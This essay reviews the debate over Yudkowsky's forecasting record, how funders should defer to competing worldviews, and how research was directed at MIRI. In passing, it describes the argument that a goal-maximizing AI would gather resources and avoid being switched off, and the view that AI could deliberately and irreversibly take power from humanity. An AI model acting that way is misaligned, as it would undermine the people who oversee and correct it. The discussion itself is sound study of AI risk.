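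That narrows the disagreement, but no event could settle the rest. An estimate of 50 percent could have been too high on the evidence of 2012 even if AI causes a catastrophe, and fair even if it doesn't. Readers have to judge the old arguments for themselves, and people who already find them convincing will see no overconfidence.

The fifth example involves a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles follow a few consistency rules acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Some arguments for AI risk start from this theorem. A highly intelligent system would presumably avoid inconsistent choices, since they waste resources, so it would look like a maximizer. Nearly any maximizer would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Yudkowsky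 gave an argument of this kind at the start of an introductory talk in 2016.

Shah had published an influential objection that consistency alone implies very little about a system's behaviour, because some utility function fits almost anything the system might do. For example, a robot that only twitches is maximizing a function that scores twitching highly. Concluding that a system is dangerous requires an assumption about which goals it has, and the theorem doesn't supply one.

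Garfinkel counted the 2016 talk as another case of Yudkowsky overrating an argument, but Shah himself was more generous. He thought the talk could be a compressed version of an argument he had some sympathy for, though much less than Yudkowsky seemed to have. As Shah put it, people will build AI systems to get things done, and such systems may well keep their beliefs about the world separate from their goals, in which case bad goals would be dangerous for the familiar reasons. This example probably should not count for much, and Garfinkel later said he would add caveats to it or drop it.

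### Had Yudkowsky acknowledged his mistakes?

Garfinkel's last point is that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. A forecaster's bad error is a weaker guide to his next forecast if he has worked out why he made it.

His defenders thought the charge was plainly false. Bensinger cited an essay series of about 20,000 words in which Yudkowsky goes over his early errors, with titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Habryka found a later passage in which Yudkowsky calls himself "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had expected transcendent AI in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. Habryka read it as Yudkowsky's admission that he had been really wrong and had not yet learned to think in probabilities. Yudkowsky still believes most of what he said in the disputed examples, so apologizing for it would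 be dishonest.

Garfinkel complained more specifically that the essays about the early errors, as he read them, explained why Yudkowsky took so long to see that alignment was hard. He wanted something like an acknowledgment that Yudkowsky had spent years trying to prevent extinction by nanotechnology and had been wrong, with an account of how that affects his forecasts about AI. Garfinkel couldn't find one, though he allowed that it might exist in so large a body of writing. So Yudkowsky had admitted that he was wrong as a young man and had written at length about one kind of mistake, but it is unclear whether he had drawn the lesson that matters most for his estimate of doom.

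Yudkowsky had no time to check the post before it appeared, and other people made most of the arguments in his defense. This was a problem because the dispute was about whether he learns from his errors.

Yudkowsky's later record is also hard to score. He has said that he considers naming particular years for AGI "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and he worries that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Avoiding such forecasts may be good for thinking, but it leaves outsiders with few recent predictions to check, which is one reason the argument kept returning to 1999.

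### What can a one-sided list show?

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in the post. He wrote that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and that there was about a 50 percent chance he would later want to correct something. He thought the selection was fair because many people already had great respect for Yudkowsky, who often drew attention to his own successes.

One commenter replied with a story about a woman known for being extremely moral. Someone hires an investigator to find every bad thing she has done, and publishes the list. Since nobody's record is spotless, readers should think less of her only if the list is worse than they would have expected from a determined search, and better of her if it is milder.

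Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that, among thinkers who have published bold forecasts for two decades, a determined searcher could compile a list of mistakes as bad as Garfinkel's for 90 percent of the overconfident ones and 60 percent of the well-calibrated ones (those who are right about 70 percent of the time when they say "70 percent"). A reader who initially sees a 50 percent chance that Yudkowsky is overconfident should raise that to 60 percent after reading the list. If the same mistakes had turned up in a random sample of his predictions, the 90 and 60 percent might instead be 50 and 10 percent, and she should raise her estimate to 83 percent.

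Some people who opposed the post still agreed that Yudkowsky seemed overconfident. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, downvoted it but agreed that there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. A commenter who ranked Yudkowsky among the ten best people in the world to defer to said that he seemed overconfident "not just now but historically". Both knew his work well and wanted readers to take it seriously, so their agreement on this point is probably stronger evidence than another item on Garfinkel's list would be.

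However, not all of Yudkowsky's errors made doom seem more imminent. Bensinger recalled that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky probably expected AGI later than many other people who worried about it, and that he thought Go would take longer to solve than his colleague Carl Shulman did.

In a long digression on quantum mechanics, commenters debated how much overconfidence should count against someone who may be right. Yudkowsky had argued that the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event really occurs, is obviously correct. A former physicist in the thread agreed, and thought Yudkowsky deserved extra credit for saying so without hedging. Christiano thought the substance of Yudkowsky's argument had held up fine, but that he was wrong to compare it with the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, which would hold even if physicists were deeply mistaken about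 quantum theory.

A standard way of scoring forecasts gives each one the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Under this rule, a person who says 99.9 percent instead of 90 gains 0.15 bits if the claim is true and loses 6.6 bits if it is false. The higher number raises the expected score only if such claims are true more than about 98 percent of the time. The former physicist was therefore correct that confidence earns credit, though nobody has yet found a way to score many-worlds itself. The credit is small, and one mistake cancels the gain from more than forty successes.

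Even if Yudkowsky is overconfident, Garfinkel's thesis doesn't follow, because it compares Yudkowsky with other people who have thought hard about the subject, and the post examines nobody else's record. In reflections added after the discussion, Garfinkel accepted that his central claim was "importantly under-supported". If he rewrote the post, he would either defend the claim properly or present the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are. He also wished he had explained how he chose the examples. From reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He realized he couldn't defend such a broad claim, so he published the examples without it.

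When Garfinkel repeated the impression in his reflections, Habryka fairly objected that the two clear failures came from the same early stage. The list is good evidence about that stage, but its examples from other stages will persuade only readers who already share Garfinkel's view of the arguments.

He still maintained that exaggerated estimates of doom can distort careers and funding and make people needlessly miserable, that many people defer to Yudkowsky, and that discussing an influential thinker's record in public is legitimate. Bensinger agreed with much of this. He thought people deferred far too much to Yudkowsky because they deferred too much to everybody, but he would still have given Yudkowsky a relatively large share of whatever deference remained.

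### Do pioneers deserve extra weight?

Ngo thought Garfinkel was asking for the wrong virtue. Breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, he argued, and "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. Because good original ideas are so rare, Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then still give his general outlook substantial weight. (He and Shah went on to argue about what this would mean for dividing money and people.)

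The commenter who had put Yudkowsky in the top ten went further and claimed that from about 2004 to 2014, nobody was a better person to defer to on AGI and its risks. He later decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better. He compared Yudkowsky with Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before others did but also expected the Nazis to win the war. In a later exchange he counted one of the embarrassing forecasts in Yudkowsky's favour, the 1999 prediction that transcendent AI would come around 2020. He argued that the date was too early, but that nearly everyone else was saying such AI would never come or wasn't worth thinking about.

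Branwen added that in the 1990s, even people on the most alarmed mailing lists often assumed that any sufficiently advanced AI would automatically share human values. Many researchers who now disagree with Yudkowsky about details work in a field that he did more than anyone to create.

These are good reasons to have listened to Yudkowsky early, but it is less clear that they are reasons to adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference, all else equal, partly because they have had longer to think. But he gave several grounds for caution, including that pioneers may be attached to their theories and have had less chance to show that they can change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was publicly dismissive of AI risk, later came to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been slow. That is some evidence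 of good judgement, of a kind that someone who believed in the danger from the start can't supply.

Another worry is that people may recognize a danger early because they are overconfident. If a hundred people each devoted their lives to a different neglected danger on equally thin evidence, and ten of the dangers turned out to be serious, those ten people would be remembered as visionaries. Yet the evidence would have justified only about 10 percent confidence when they made up their minds, and their success would give no reason to expect their next estimates to be better than other people's. Another commenter similarly argued that someone inclined to see doom everywhere will spend more time looking for it, and so may well find a real danger that everyone else has missed.

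Yudkowsky gave reasons, and many people who examined them came to agree that the problem is serious, so he wasn't simply lucky. Ngo found the effective altruism movement's shift toward Yudkowsky's views much more compelling than anything in Garfinkel's post.

That shift is weaker evidence if people didn't make it independently, and the movement had been reading Yudkowsky's essays for years. Garfinkel replied by imagining someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but these would have stayed much closer to zero than to 50 percent. The early warning would have been valuable, but the 50 percent estimate would probably still have been too high.

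The same reasoning applies to AI. Some researchers used to ignore the danger and now give it, say, a 10 percent chance. Their change of mind is evidence that Yudkowsky identified a real risk. Their estimate is also evidence against a 99 percent chance, since they reached it after studying the arguments.

Whether Yudkowsky had the key ideas first is also less clear than the word "pioneer" suggests. One commenter found a December 1998 mailing list discussion in which Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a system could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally, an idea that became central to the case for AI risk.

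Garfinkel also denied that Yudkowsky's influence is in itself a reason to trust him. He argued that readers would have the same reasons to trust Yudkowsky if he had never published his ideas and a freak magnetic storm had put them in readers' heads instead. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's decision to publish the ideas and spend his career on them showed correct judgement about what was important. That seems true, but it is a better reason to trust his sense of what matters than to trust his numerical estimates.

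Much of the disagreement arises because the claims are about different periods. In 2005 hardly anyone else had thought about the alignment of advanced AI for long, so a newcomer who wanted to defer had few alternatives to Yudkowsky. By 2022 dozens of people had many years of experience, and several of them had argued with him at length. His head start was a weaker reason to defer to him by then, because the difference between twenty years of thought and ten matters less than the difference between five and none. The claim about 2004 to 2014 and Garfinkel's thesis about 2022 could both be roughly right.

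On the day Garfinkel's post appeared, Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. He disagreed that researchers can learn little from experiments before the decisive attempt, and he expected AI to become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Ngo told people to read that list instead of Garfinkel's post. Garfinkel thought the list was more useful than his post, but he expected newcomers to keep deferring to somebody and thought they should know about track records too. He is surely right about newcomers, since a reader who can't tell which of two experts has the better argument is still in the position Goldman described.

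### The contested forecasts in late 2026

Yudkowsky's 2008 view of computing power has held up badly. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from companies that train them in enormous data centres, and no small team in a basement has produced a rival. An undiscovered method that needs far less computing power may still exist, but he was forecasting how AGI would probably arrive, and such a method has not come first.

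The forecast of sudden progress is harder to judge because it has two parts. The first was that AI would matter little to the wider world until a small group made its breakthrough. That part has failed, since AI already does a good deal of paid work, including coding for Nathan Lambert, who once doubted that it would. The second was that a system which reached a critical point would far surpass people within weeks or months. Nothing has yet tested this, and gradual progress up to the critical point wouldn't rule it out. Rapid progress in recent years also counts against Hanson's long timelines, which Christiano was already criticizing in 2022.

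Yudkowsky's forecast of doom is also unresolved. He attached no year to it, so humanity's survival to 2026 is very little evidence against it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did give probabilities for one event whose outcome is now known. In late 2021 they estimated the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano put it at under 8 percent, and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers.

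Yudkowsky did better, but both men had thought the result unlikely. He had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted their general pictures of AI progress equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. If no AI had reached gold, the odds would have shifted only slightly towards Christiano, to about 11 to 10. The two-to-one update is a real gain for Yudkowsky, and it came from a dated, numerical forecast of the kind he has usually avoided. But the wager was about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so someone could accept the full update and still have no reason to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 99.

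## How should trust in a thinker affect what an organization receives?

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but in the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* they argued at length about what someone who trusts him should do with their money or time. Ngo had told Garfinkel that exact probabilities matter much less than which ideas people take seriously. Shah thought this was a researcher's view, since people dividing up a budget today need the numbers.

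Cotton-Barratt points out that a person can defer on questions of fact or on what to do. Shah started from deference about facts, while Ngo was defending deference about what to do, and it took them much of the thread to sort out the difference.

### Adopting the thinker's estimates

One of Shah's examples was whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI. Preventing extinction by a pandemic matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway, so if the chance that AI does is p, the value of that work shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At 99.99 percent, which Shah had heard was Yudkowsky's estimate, the factor is 10,000. Shah's own estimate was below 50 percent, which gives a factor of less than 2. A funder who replaced Shah's estimate with Yudkowsky's would value biosecurity thousands of times less.

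He also imagined an organization devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management skills, and that the rest of the alignment field, fully funded, could cut it by no more than 0.01. On those figures, improving Yudkowsky's productivity is a thousand times as important as all other alignment work. Shah himself would have called it 10 to 100 times less important, so the two views differ by a factor of at least 10,000. (He left aside whether such an organization could succeed.)

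Ngo found these numbers wild and possibly uncharitable. Shah answered that he was trying to predict Yudkowsky's views accurately, and that people who assume Yudkowsky must mean something more moderate are usually wrong. But Shah had heard the figure of 10 percentage points second-hand too. The biosecurity result also depends heavily on the estimated probability of doom. At 95 percent, the other guess in the thread, the factor is 20 instead of 10,000.

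Ngo mainly objected that Shah was deferring on one question at a time. Yudkowsky thinks AI is extremely dangerous, but Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky also thinks money can do very little about it. A funder who adopts Yudkowsky's view of the danger but keeps her own optimism about what money can do can reach a more extreme conclusion than either she or Yudkowsky would reach alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks biosecurity work would avert a 1 percent risk of extinction, provided AI doesn't kill everyone first, and that alignment work would cut AI risk by 1 percentage point. If she puts the chance of AI doom at 50 percent, alignment work is twice as valuable as biosecurity work. If she adopts only the 99.99 percent estimate, alignment work becomes 10,000 times as valuable. If she also accepts that alignment work would cut AI risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the ratio falls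 to 100.

Shah replied that money could still be useful if Yudkowsky's view were right. For example, a funder could pay relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week seriously engaging with the arguments, or try to get human brains running on computers before AGI arrives. Ngo was happy to support costly projects like these as long as people with other views would expect them to do little harm. Neither project is much like a grant to an ordinary alignment nonprofit, so a funder who deferred to Yudkowsky this thoroughly might give less to most of the field.

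### Giving the thinker a share of influence

In his own calculation, Ngo assumed that the hypothetical organization's value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims behind his research. If Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of those claims and Ngo is 10 percent sure, someone who defers entirely to Yudkowsky will value the organization nine times as highly as someone who defers entirely to Ngo.

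But the people in the thread were considering a smaller change. A funder might treat Yudkowsky like any other alignment researcher, or she might halve his 90 percent to correct for overconfidence and then give the result about 30 percent of her deference weight. Ngo assumed for simplicity that all other researchers share his own view. Without the extra deference, the organization's value is 0.1. With it, the value is

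0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205.

That is about twice as high, which Ngo considered a small difference. He thought it should very rarely change a decision to reject a grant in a field like alignment, where other uncertainties are much larger. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that in areas such as nuclear policy, every strategy might make war more likely, and a factor of two could decide whether a grant does good or harm. Ngo hadn't thought much about nuclear policy, but in alignment he expected that altruists should mostly avoid work where the benefits and harms are that close.

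Shah asked why Ngo had left out the option of giving substantial weight to Yudkowsky's actual views without halving anything. Shah said he would be inclined to do this if he had no expertise in AI.

| How the funder defers | Calculation | Value | Compared with no extra deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight for Yudkowsky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1× |
| 30% weight, confidence halved | 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.205 | about 2× |
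| 30% weight, confidence unchanged | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.34 | 3.4× |
| Complete deference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9× |

None of these differences is close to 10,000, and Shah thought the method was at fault. He tried it on a familiar comparison in global health, between deworming programs and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Suppose one person thinks the supporters of deworming are 70 percent likely to be right and another thinks they are 50 percent likely to be. By Ngo's method, their valuations of deworming could differ by at most a factor of 1.4, and Shah wrote of this result that "something has clearly gone wrong here."

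Ngo's sum assumes that everyone expects the organization to do the same amount of good if the claims are true, so that amount cancels out. If Yudkowsky expected a payoff 100 times as large as Ngo did, the sum would be 0.3 × 0.45 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 13.6, which is 136 times the original 0.1. The factor of two therefore depends on this simplifying assumption, not just on a modest deference weight.

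Shah also objected that a funder has to compare two actions, and Ngo had rated only one. The thousandfold ratio in Shah's example came from a high estimate of Yudkowsky's work and a very low estimate of everyone else's, and rating the organization alone leaves out the second estimate.

Ngo rejected both demands. He wanted the funder to work out which overall policy each worldview recommends, and then find a compromise between those policies. If the funder gives a worldview 1 percent of her resources, its favourite projects get 1 percent, even if its supporters think those projects are thousands of times better than the alternatives. Ngo called this a feature of the approach. He was drawing on Open Philanthropy's practice of worldview diversification. Open Philanthropy considers several worldviews plausible and is drawn to grants that look outstanding on only some of them.

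### How much the weights matter

Shah restated Ngo's proposal as a procedure in which the funder picks a panel of people to defer to, gives each a weight, and divides her resources among the policies they recommend in proportion to those weights. He accepted that this was reasonable and that most of his earlier calculations made little sense under it. But the allocation now depends almost entirely on the weights, so lowering someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

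Ngo expected the effect on everyone else to be smaller than that, because people with different worldviews care about different decisions and can trade. Yudkowsky's side might get some of the reading list for the most promising new researchers, but it wouldn't get all the biosecurity money. Shah pointed out that every side can use more money and time. Bargaining stops them from wasting resources fighting each other but doesn't add to the total, so going from 10 to 20 percent still doubles what one side has to spend.

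Ngo answered that doubling the funding for AI alignment wouldn't change much, since nobody knew how to use more of it. That claim was about the whole field in 2022. For a single institute, Shah's point seems clearly right, and MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was well short of its goal before Moskovitz's gift arrived.

Shah added that organizations compete for people as well as money. In his example, if the community sends 10 percent of newcomers to MIRI fellowships and then doubles the weight it gives Yudkowsky, it should send 20 percent. Ngo agreed that this would be a big change. But he was most excited about people who act on strong worldviews of their own, so he thought deference should guide careers much less than it guides money.

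The rule a donor uses to combine worldviews can affect an organization's funding as much as the weight she gives each one. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built a tool for exploring such rules, which include following one's favourite theory, voting and bargaining. Suppose a donor's trust in different thinkers leads her to give 40 percent weight to a worldview that favours MIRI, 35 percent to one that favours a group running experiments on existing models, and 25 percent to one that favours biosecurity. With these weights, MIRI gets everything if she follows the view she trusts most, and 40 percent if she divides the money in proportion. It gets nothing if she uses a majority vote and the biosecurity worldview favours the experimental group over MIRI.

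### What should set the weights?

Shah described deference as a series of shortcuts. Ideally, a person would consider every possible action and take the best one. That takes too long, so she considers only actions that experienced people have suggested. Evaluating those is also hard, so she does whatever the experts recommend, dividing her resources according to how much good she expects each expert's recommendations to do. That is hard to estimate too, so she uses a proxy. Shah scored three proxies out of 10 for how easy each is to judge and how closely it tracks an expert's future impact.

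| Proxy | Ease of judging (Shah) | Relevance (Shah) | Relevance (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 | 1 or 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
| Coherence of the person's worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Likely results of following the person's past advice | 1 | 7 | No score |

These rough guesses show where the two men disagreed. Ngo thought calibration was a poor guide because even top experts with very good models of their field are often overconfident. It is also hard to tell whether Yudkowsky's inside view is worse calibrated than other people's, or whether he reports it while others report their all-things-considered views. Shah meant looking at a person's stated beliefs and asking how reasonable they were given what others thought at the time, not calculating a forecasting score.

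Ngo valued coherence because he thought the biggest successes often require strong, coherent views. Shah agreed that coherence might deserve a 7 across the general population, but said that most people anyone would consider deferring to are already coherent, so it does little to distinguish between them. He also saw many coherent worldviews that contradict each other and haven't obviously been proven wrong by history. Ngo replied that experts often become much less coherent when they leave the conventional part of their subject, as when machine learning researchers talk about AGI.

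Shah scores past advice as the most relevant proxy, and an example from Ngo shows why. If the futurist Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing power would drive AI progress, but only because he thought everything was predetermined and individuals couldn't change anything, he would be an excellent forecaster with no useful advice. Inaccurate forecasters can also give useful advice. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90 percent chance of arriving within a decade, when 50 percent would be right, will probably still recommend working on its safety.

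Ngo thought Yudkowsky's past advice was fairly easy to judge, since its main effect was to get people to start technical alignment work much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good overall, but he said that multiple machine learning researchers had dismissed AI risk because they found Yudkowsky off-putting. He also thought many people might have taken up alignment without Yudkowsky, since Bostrom might still have published *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell might still have given talks on the subject. He added that Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric may have led some researchers to work on the wrong problems.

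Even if Ngo is right, a donor choosing between MIRI and another alignment group would need to know how well Yudkowsky's advice about which research to do has turned out.

### Ngo's fuller account of deference

Ngo published a longer version of his view on 13 July 2022 in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (richard_ngo, 2022), which contrasts two approaches. Under the epistemic approach, a person estimates how accurate each worldview is, blends the probabilities into an all-things-considered view, and acts on that. Under the policy approach, she estimates how useful each worldview's advice is, identifies the decisions where it matters most, and combines the advice into an overall strategy.

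His example of how blending can go wrong is a college application. One adviser thinks a student will probably get into MIT and regret going. Another thinks she has almost no chance, but would be happy there. With invented numbers, the first adviser might give her a 90 percent chance of admission and a 10 percent chance of being happy if she goes, and the second might reverse the figures. Each then sees a 9 percent chance that she will get in and be happy. If she first averages their estimates, she gets 50 percent for each question, and so a 25 percent chance of getting in and being happy. The blended figures look fairly encouraging, even though both advisers would tell her not to put much effort into applying.

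A donor could overrate a research institute in the same way. One expert might expect its researchers to solve their mathematical problems but see no practical benefit in the solutions, while another thinks a solution would be decisive but is out of reach.

Ngo had other reasons for preferring policies. Blending expected values can let one worldview control every decision simply because its supporters claim enormous stakes. Accuracy can also be a poor guide to usefulness, because someone who never believes extreme claims will usually be right but may miss the one that matters. He therefore wanted people to give more weight to novel, directionally correct predictions than to precise calibration. Yudkowsky fares better by that standard than by Garfinkel's, though his 1999 nanotechnology forecast does badly by both.

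The policy approach has difficulties, several of which Ngo acknowledged. There is no formal method for finding a fair compromise. Advice is harder to score than predictions, because someone advised about a dozen areas may enter only one of them. The imagined representatives of each worldview can negotiate well only if they understand each other, but deference was supposed to spare people the work of developing that understanding. Ngo thought people could still manage simple bargains by intuition. This seems plausible for a budget, since each side can usually fund its most important projects with half the money.

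A commenter on the post thought the policy approach was a step in the wrong direction because it treats each worldview as a black box. He argued that in practice a worldview contains strong claims about a few things and little about the rest, so a reader can extract those claims and ask where each one holds. If two of them conflict over alignment, we may have to admit that one is wrong and nobody yet knows which. Ngo largely agreed, and said his proposal was for cases where people are almost unable to resolve the disagreement. How much a donor can resolve depends partly on her resources. A small donor may have to treat Yudkowsky's worldview as a black box, but a foundation can pay someone to examine it.

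### Where the organization's own work comes in

Neither model includes direct evidence about what an organization has produced. Shah's ideal of considering every action would include that evidence, but a funder who takes Shah's shortcuts ends up leaving it out. In Ngo's calculation, the organization's value depends on whether Yudkowsky's claims are true, and no term represents how well the organization does its job.

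A donor can value an institute pursuing Yudkowsky's agenda by multiplying her probability that his claims are true by the institute's chance of making useful progress if they are. Suppose she puts that chance at 50 percent. Ngo's form of deference raises her probability that the claims are true from 10 percent to 20.5 percent, so her valuation rises from 0.05 to about 0.10. If she then reads several careful reviews of the institute's papers and lowers the 50 percent to 10, her valuation falls to about 0.02, less than half of what it was before she deferred to Yudkowsky.

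The founder's opinion can also be evidence about this second number. When Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's agenda, he took MIRI's own confidence in it into account. But under the procedure Shah described, if a founder recommended his own institute, the weight given to his opinion would translate directly into money for it.

Confusing the two numbers could lead a donor to reward failure. Yudkowsky has long argued that alignment is extremely hard. If an institute pursuing his agenda makes little progress, his pessimism looks more accurate, and a donor who weights thinkers by the accuracy of their beliefs will give him more weight. If he recommends the institute, she will then give it more money because its research went badly.

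## How much authority did Yudkowsky have over MIRI's research?

A donor who discounts Yudkowsky's opinion of his own institute might consider the opinions of the other people who have run it. MIRI's top executive post has been held by someone else since at least 2012. If these executives judged the research for themselves, their support is further evidence that it was worth funding. Whether they did depends on how free they were to disagree with him.

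Yudkowsky seems to have had a great deal of intellectual authority at MIRI and much less formal authority, at least until 2023. Intellectual authority is the ability to settle which problems are worth working on and what counts as progress. Formal authority comes with a post. Board members, for example, appoint and remove the chief executive, who controls hiring and the budget.

### Who ran the institute

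In May 2015 Nate Soares became executive director. He replaced Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI for three years and was leaving for a research job at GiveWell (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI’s New Executive Director*). Soares had worked as a software engineer at Google and then spent about a year on MIRI's research. According to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, he had managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two" but had never led an organization professionally.

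In March 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that Malo Bourgon, until then a program management analyst, was its new chief operating officer. As second-in-command he took charge of finances, events and internal systems, and helped Soares with strategy. Yudkowsky was a senior research fellow and a member of the board, which Edwin Evans chaired.

That changed in 2023, when Bourgon became chief executive after a trial that began in February, Soares became president, and Yudkowsky replaced Evans as chair of the board. MIRI said that making Yudkowsky chair would better reflect the "de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in its strategy. So by MIRI's account, his earlier roles had understated his influence. But that doesn't show that he had been running MIRI, since Bourgon, answering questions about the change, said that Soares had definitely still been in charge before it.

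*Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) also contains the best evidence that the leaders disagreed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon had different views about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund work he chose, in addition to what the institute funded as a whole. Three budgets would have been unnecessary if everyone at MIRI had adopted Yudkowsky's judgement. But by then, according to the announcement, technical research was no longer MIRI's top priority, so the disagreement was about a shrinking part of its work.

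### Where the research directions came from

MIRI's *Our Team* page lists Soares as the primary author of most of the agent foundations agenda, including the 2014 overview he wrote with Benya Fallenstein. According to the same page, Yudkowsky's work in mathematical logic "heavily shaped" what the institute studied.

One problem from the agenda shows how both could be true. An AI that can build a more capable successor ought to check that the successor is safe before switching it on. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that accepts only what it can prove therefore has trouble trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013, and it became one of the institute's main topics in the agenda written the next year. A mathematician who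 joined MIRI to work on it could have entirely original ideas about the solution and still be working on a problem that Yudkowsky had helped to choose.

People other than Yudkowsky produced many of MIRI's results. Scott Garrabrant was the primary author of "Logical Induction" (2016), which presents a general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Yudkowsky was not a coauthor.

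In 2016 MIRI took up a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", on how to align systems built by methods like those already in use. Jessica Taylor was the lead author, and Yudkowsky was one of three co-authors. It discussed Taylor's quantilizer, an AI that chooses at random from, say, the best 1 percent of a range of ordinary actions. Such an AI is less likely to do something extreme than one that always picks the best action it can find. About half of MIRI's researchers were going to spend most of their time on this agenda, but the work shrank in 2017 when Taylor and another author left.

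A new direction at MIRI therefore needed people who wanted to lead it, and Yudkowsky's interest wasn't enough to keep one going. A donor can't tell from the two agendas whether the institute would have pursued a direction he thought was useless, since he had a part in both.

Staff accounts are less systematic, but they suggest that people had more freedom on peripheral projects than in the core research program. Kmett, a MIRI researcher, described working "around the edges", on projects where his own aims and MIRI's overlapped. Some of these projects needed more outside feedback than he could get while working in private. Sabien, another employee, declined to speak for Yudkowsky, Soares or the other advanced researchers, who he said were above his "intellectual pay grade". He was probably being modest, but he was also describing a ranking with several people at the top.

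In 2019 Buck Shlegeris, who split his time at MIRI between research and recruitment, took questions from the public without clearing his answers with anyone at the institute. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he wondered how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" will think their research direction is misguided. He did most of the technical interviews for engineering jobs, so Yudkowsky wasn't personally vetting every recruit. Shlegeris has also said that he did pretty badly when he first tried to judge from online writing whether MIRI's research directions were good.

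He was probably not unusual. *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI* is by a contractor who had worked full time on a MIRI project. When the project ended, the contractor felt very confused about what sort of research would make AI safe, and didn't know which considerations would settle the question. People can do good work on a problem that someone else picked, as most junior scientists do, but their presence at MIRI is then poor evidence that the problem was the right one.

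### Taylor's account of pressure to defer

The most detailed first-hand criticism is Taylor's (2021) *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected group that teaches reasoning techniques.) Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She thinks she did some of her best research there and doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google. Much of her post is about mental health in the surrounding community, but several of her claims are about how people there judged ideas.

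Taylor recalls that in 2017 the leaders of both groups came to expect human-level AI much sooner than before. She disagreed, and says that people tried hard to change her mind. They also discouraged her from publishing a blog post with her own estimate, because they thought open discussion of the subject would bring AI sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted AI was coming soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how to reason.

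This argument from rank is a bad one because Taylor could have been right about timing even if Yudkowsky was the better thinker overall. But she doesn't attribute the remark to anyone at MIRI, and she later added a note that Yudkowsky would "aggressively disagree" with that way of reasoning.

Taylor also recalls several people saying that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. Anna Salamon, who led CFAR, once objected that Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, was causing someone at the institute to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took this to mean that the community needed to agree on who its leaders were. Salamon told Taylor years later that she had worried about bias, because Vassar was prompting people to lower their opinions and never to raise them.

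Of Taylor's claims, the one about secrecy may matter most for how MIRI judged its research. She says that even before the formal non-disclosure policy of 2018, many researchers were on secret projects and were told not to ask each other what they were working on. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. If that is accurate, only a few executives could have compared projects. Most of the staff would have had to defer to them, even if nobody demanded it, because they didn't know enough about most of the work to criticize it.

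### The replies

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, and he praised her contributions, including quantilizers. But he recognized some of the conversations she described and felt she had misunderstood him, which he said had happened regularly before she left. For example, she had written that he often talked about the need for a plan to save the world, such as having a limited AI design the nanotechnology to copy a human mind into a computer. Soares said this was his best concrete idea at the time, but that he wasn't very confident in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor answered that she hadn't meant to present the plan as fixed, and linked to his comment from her post.

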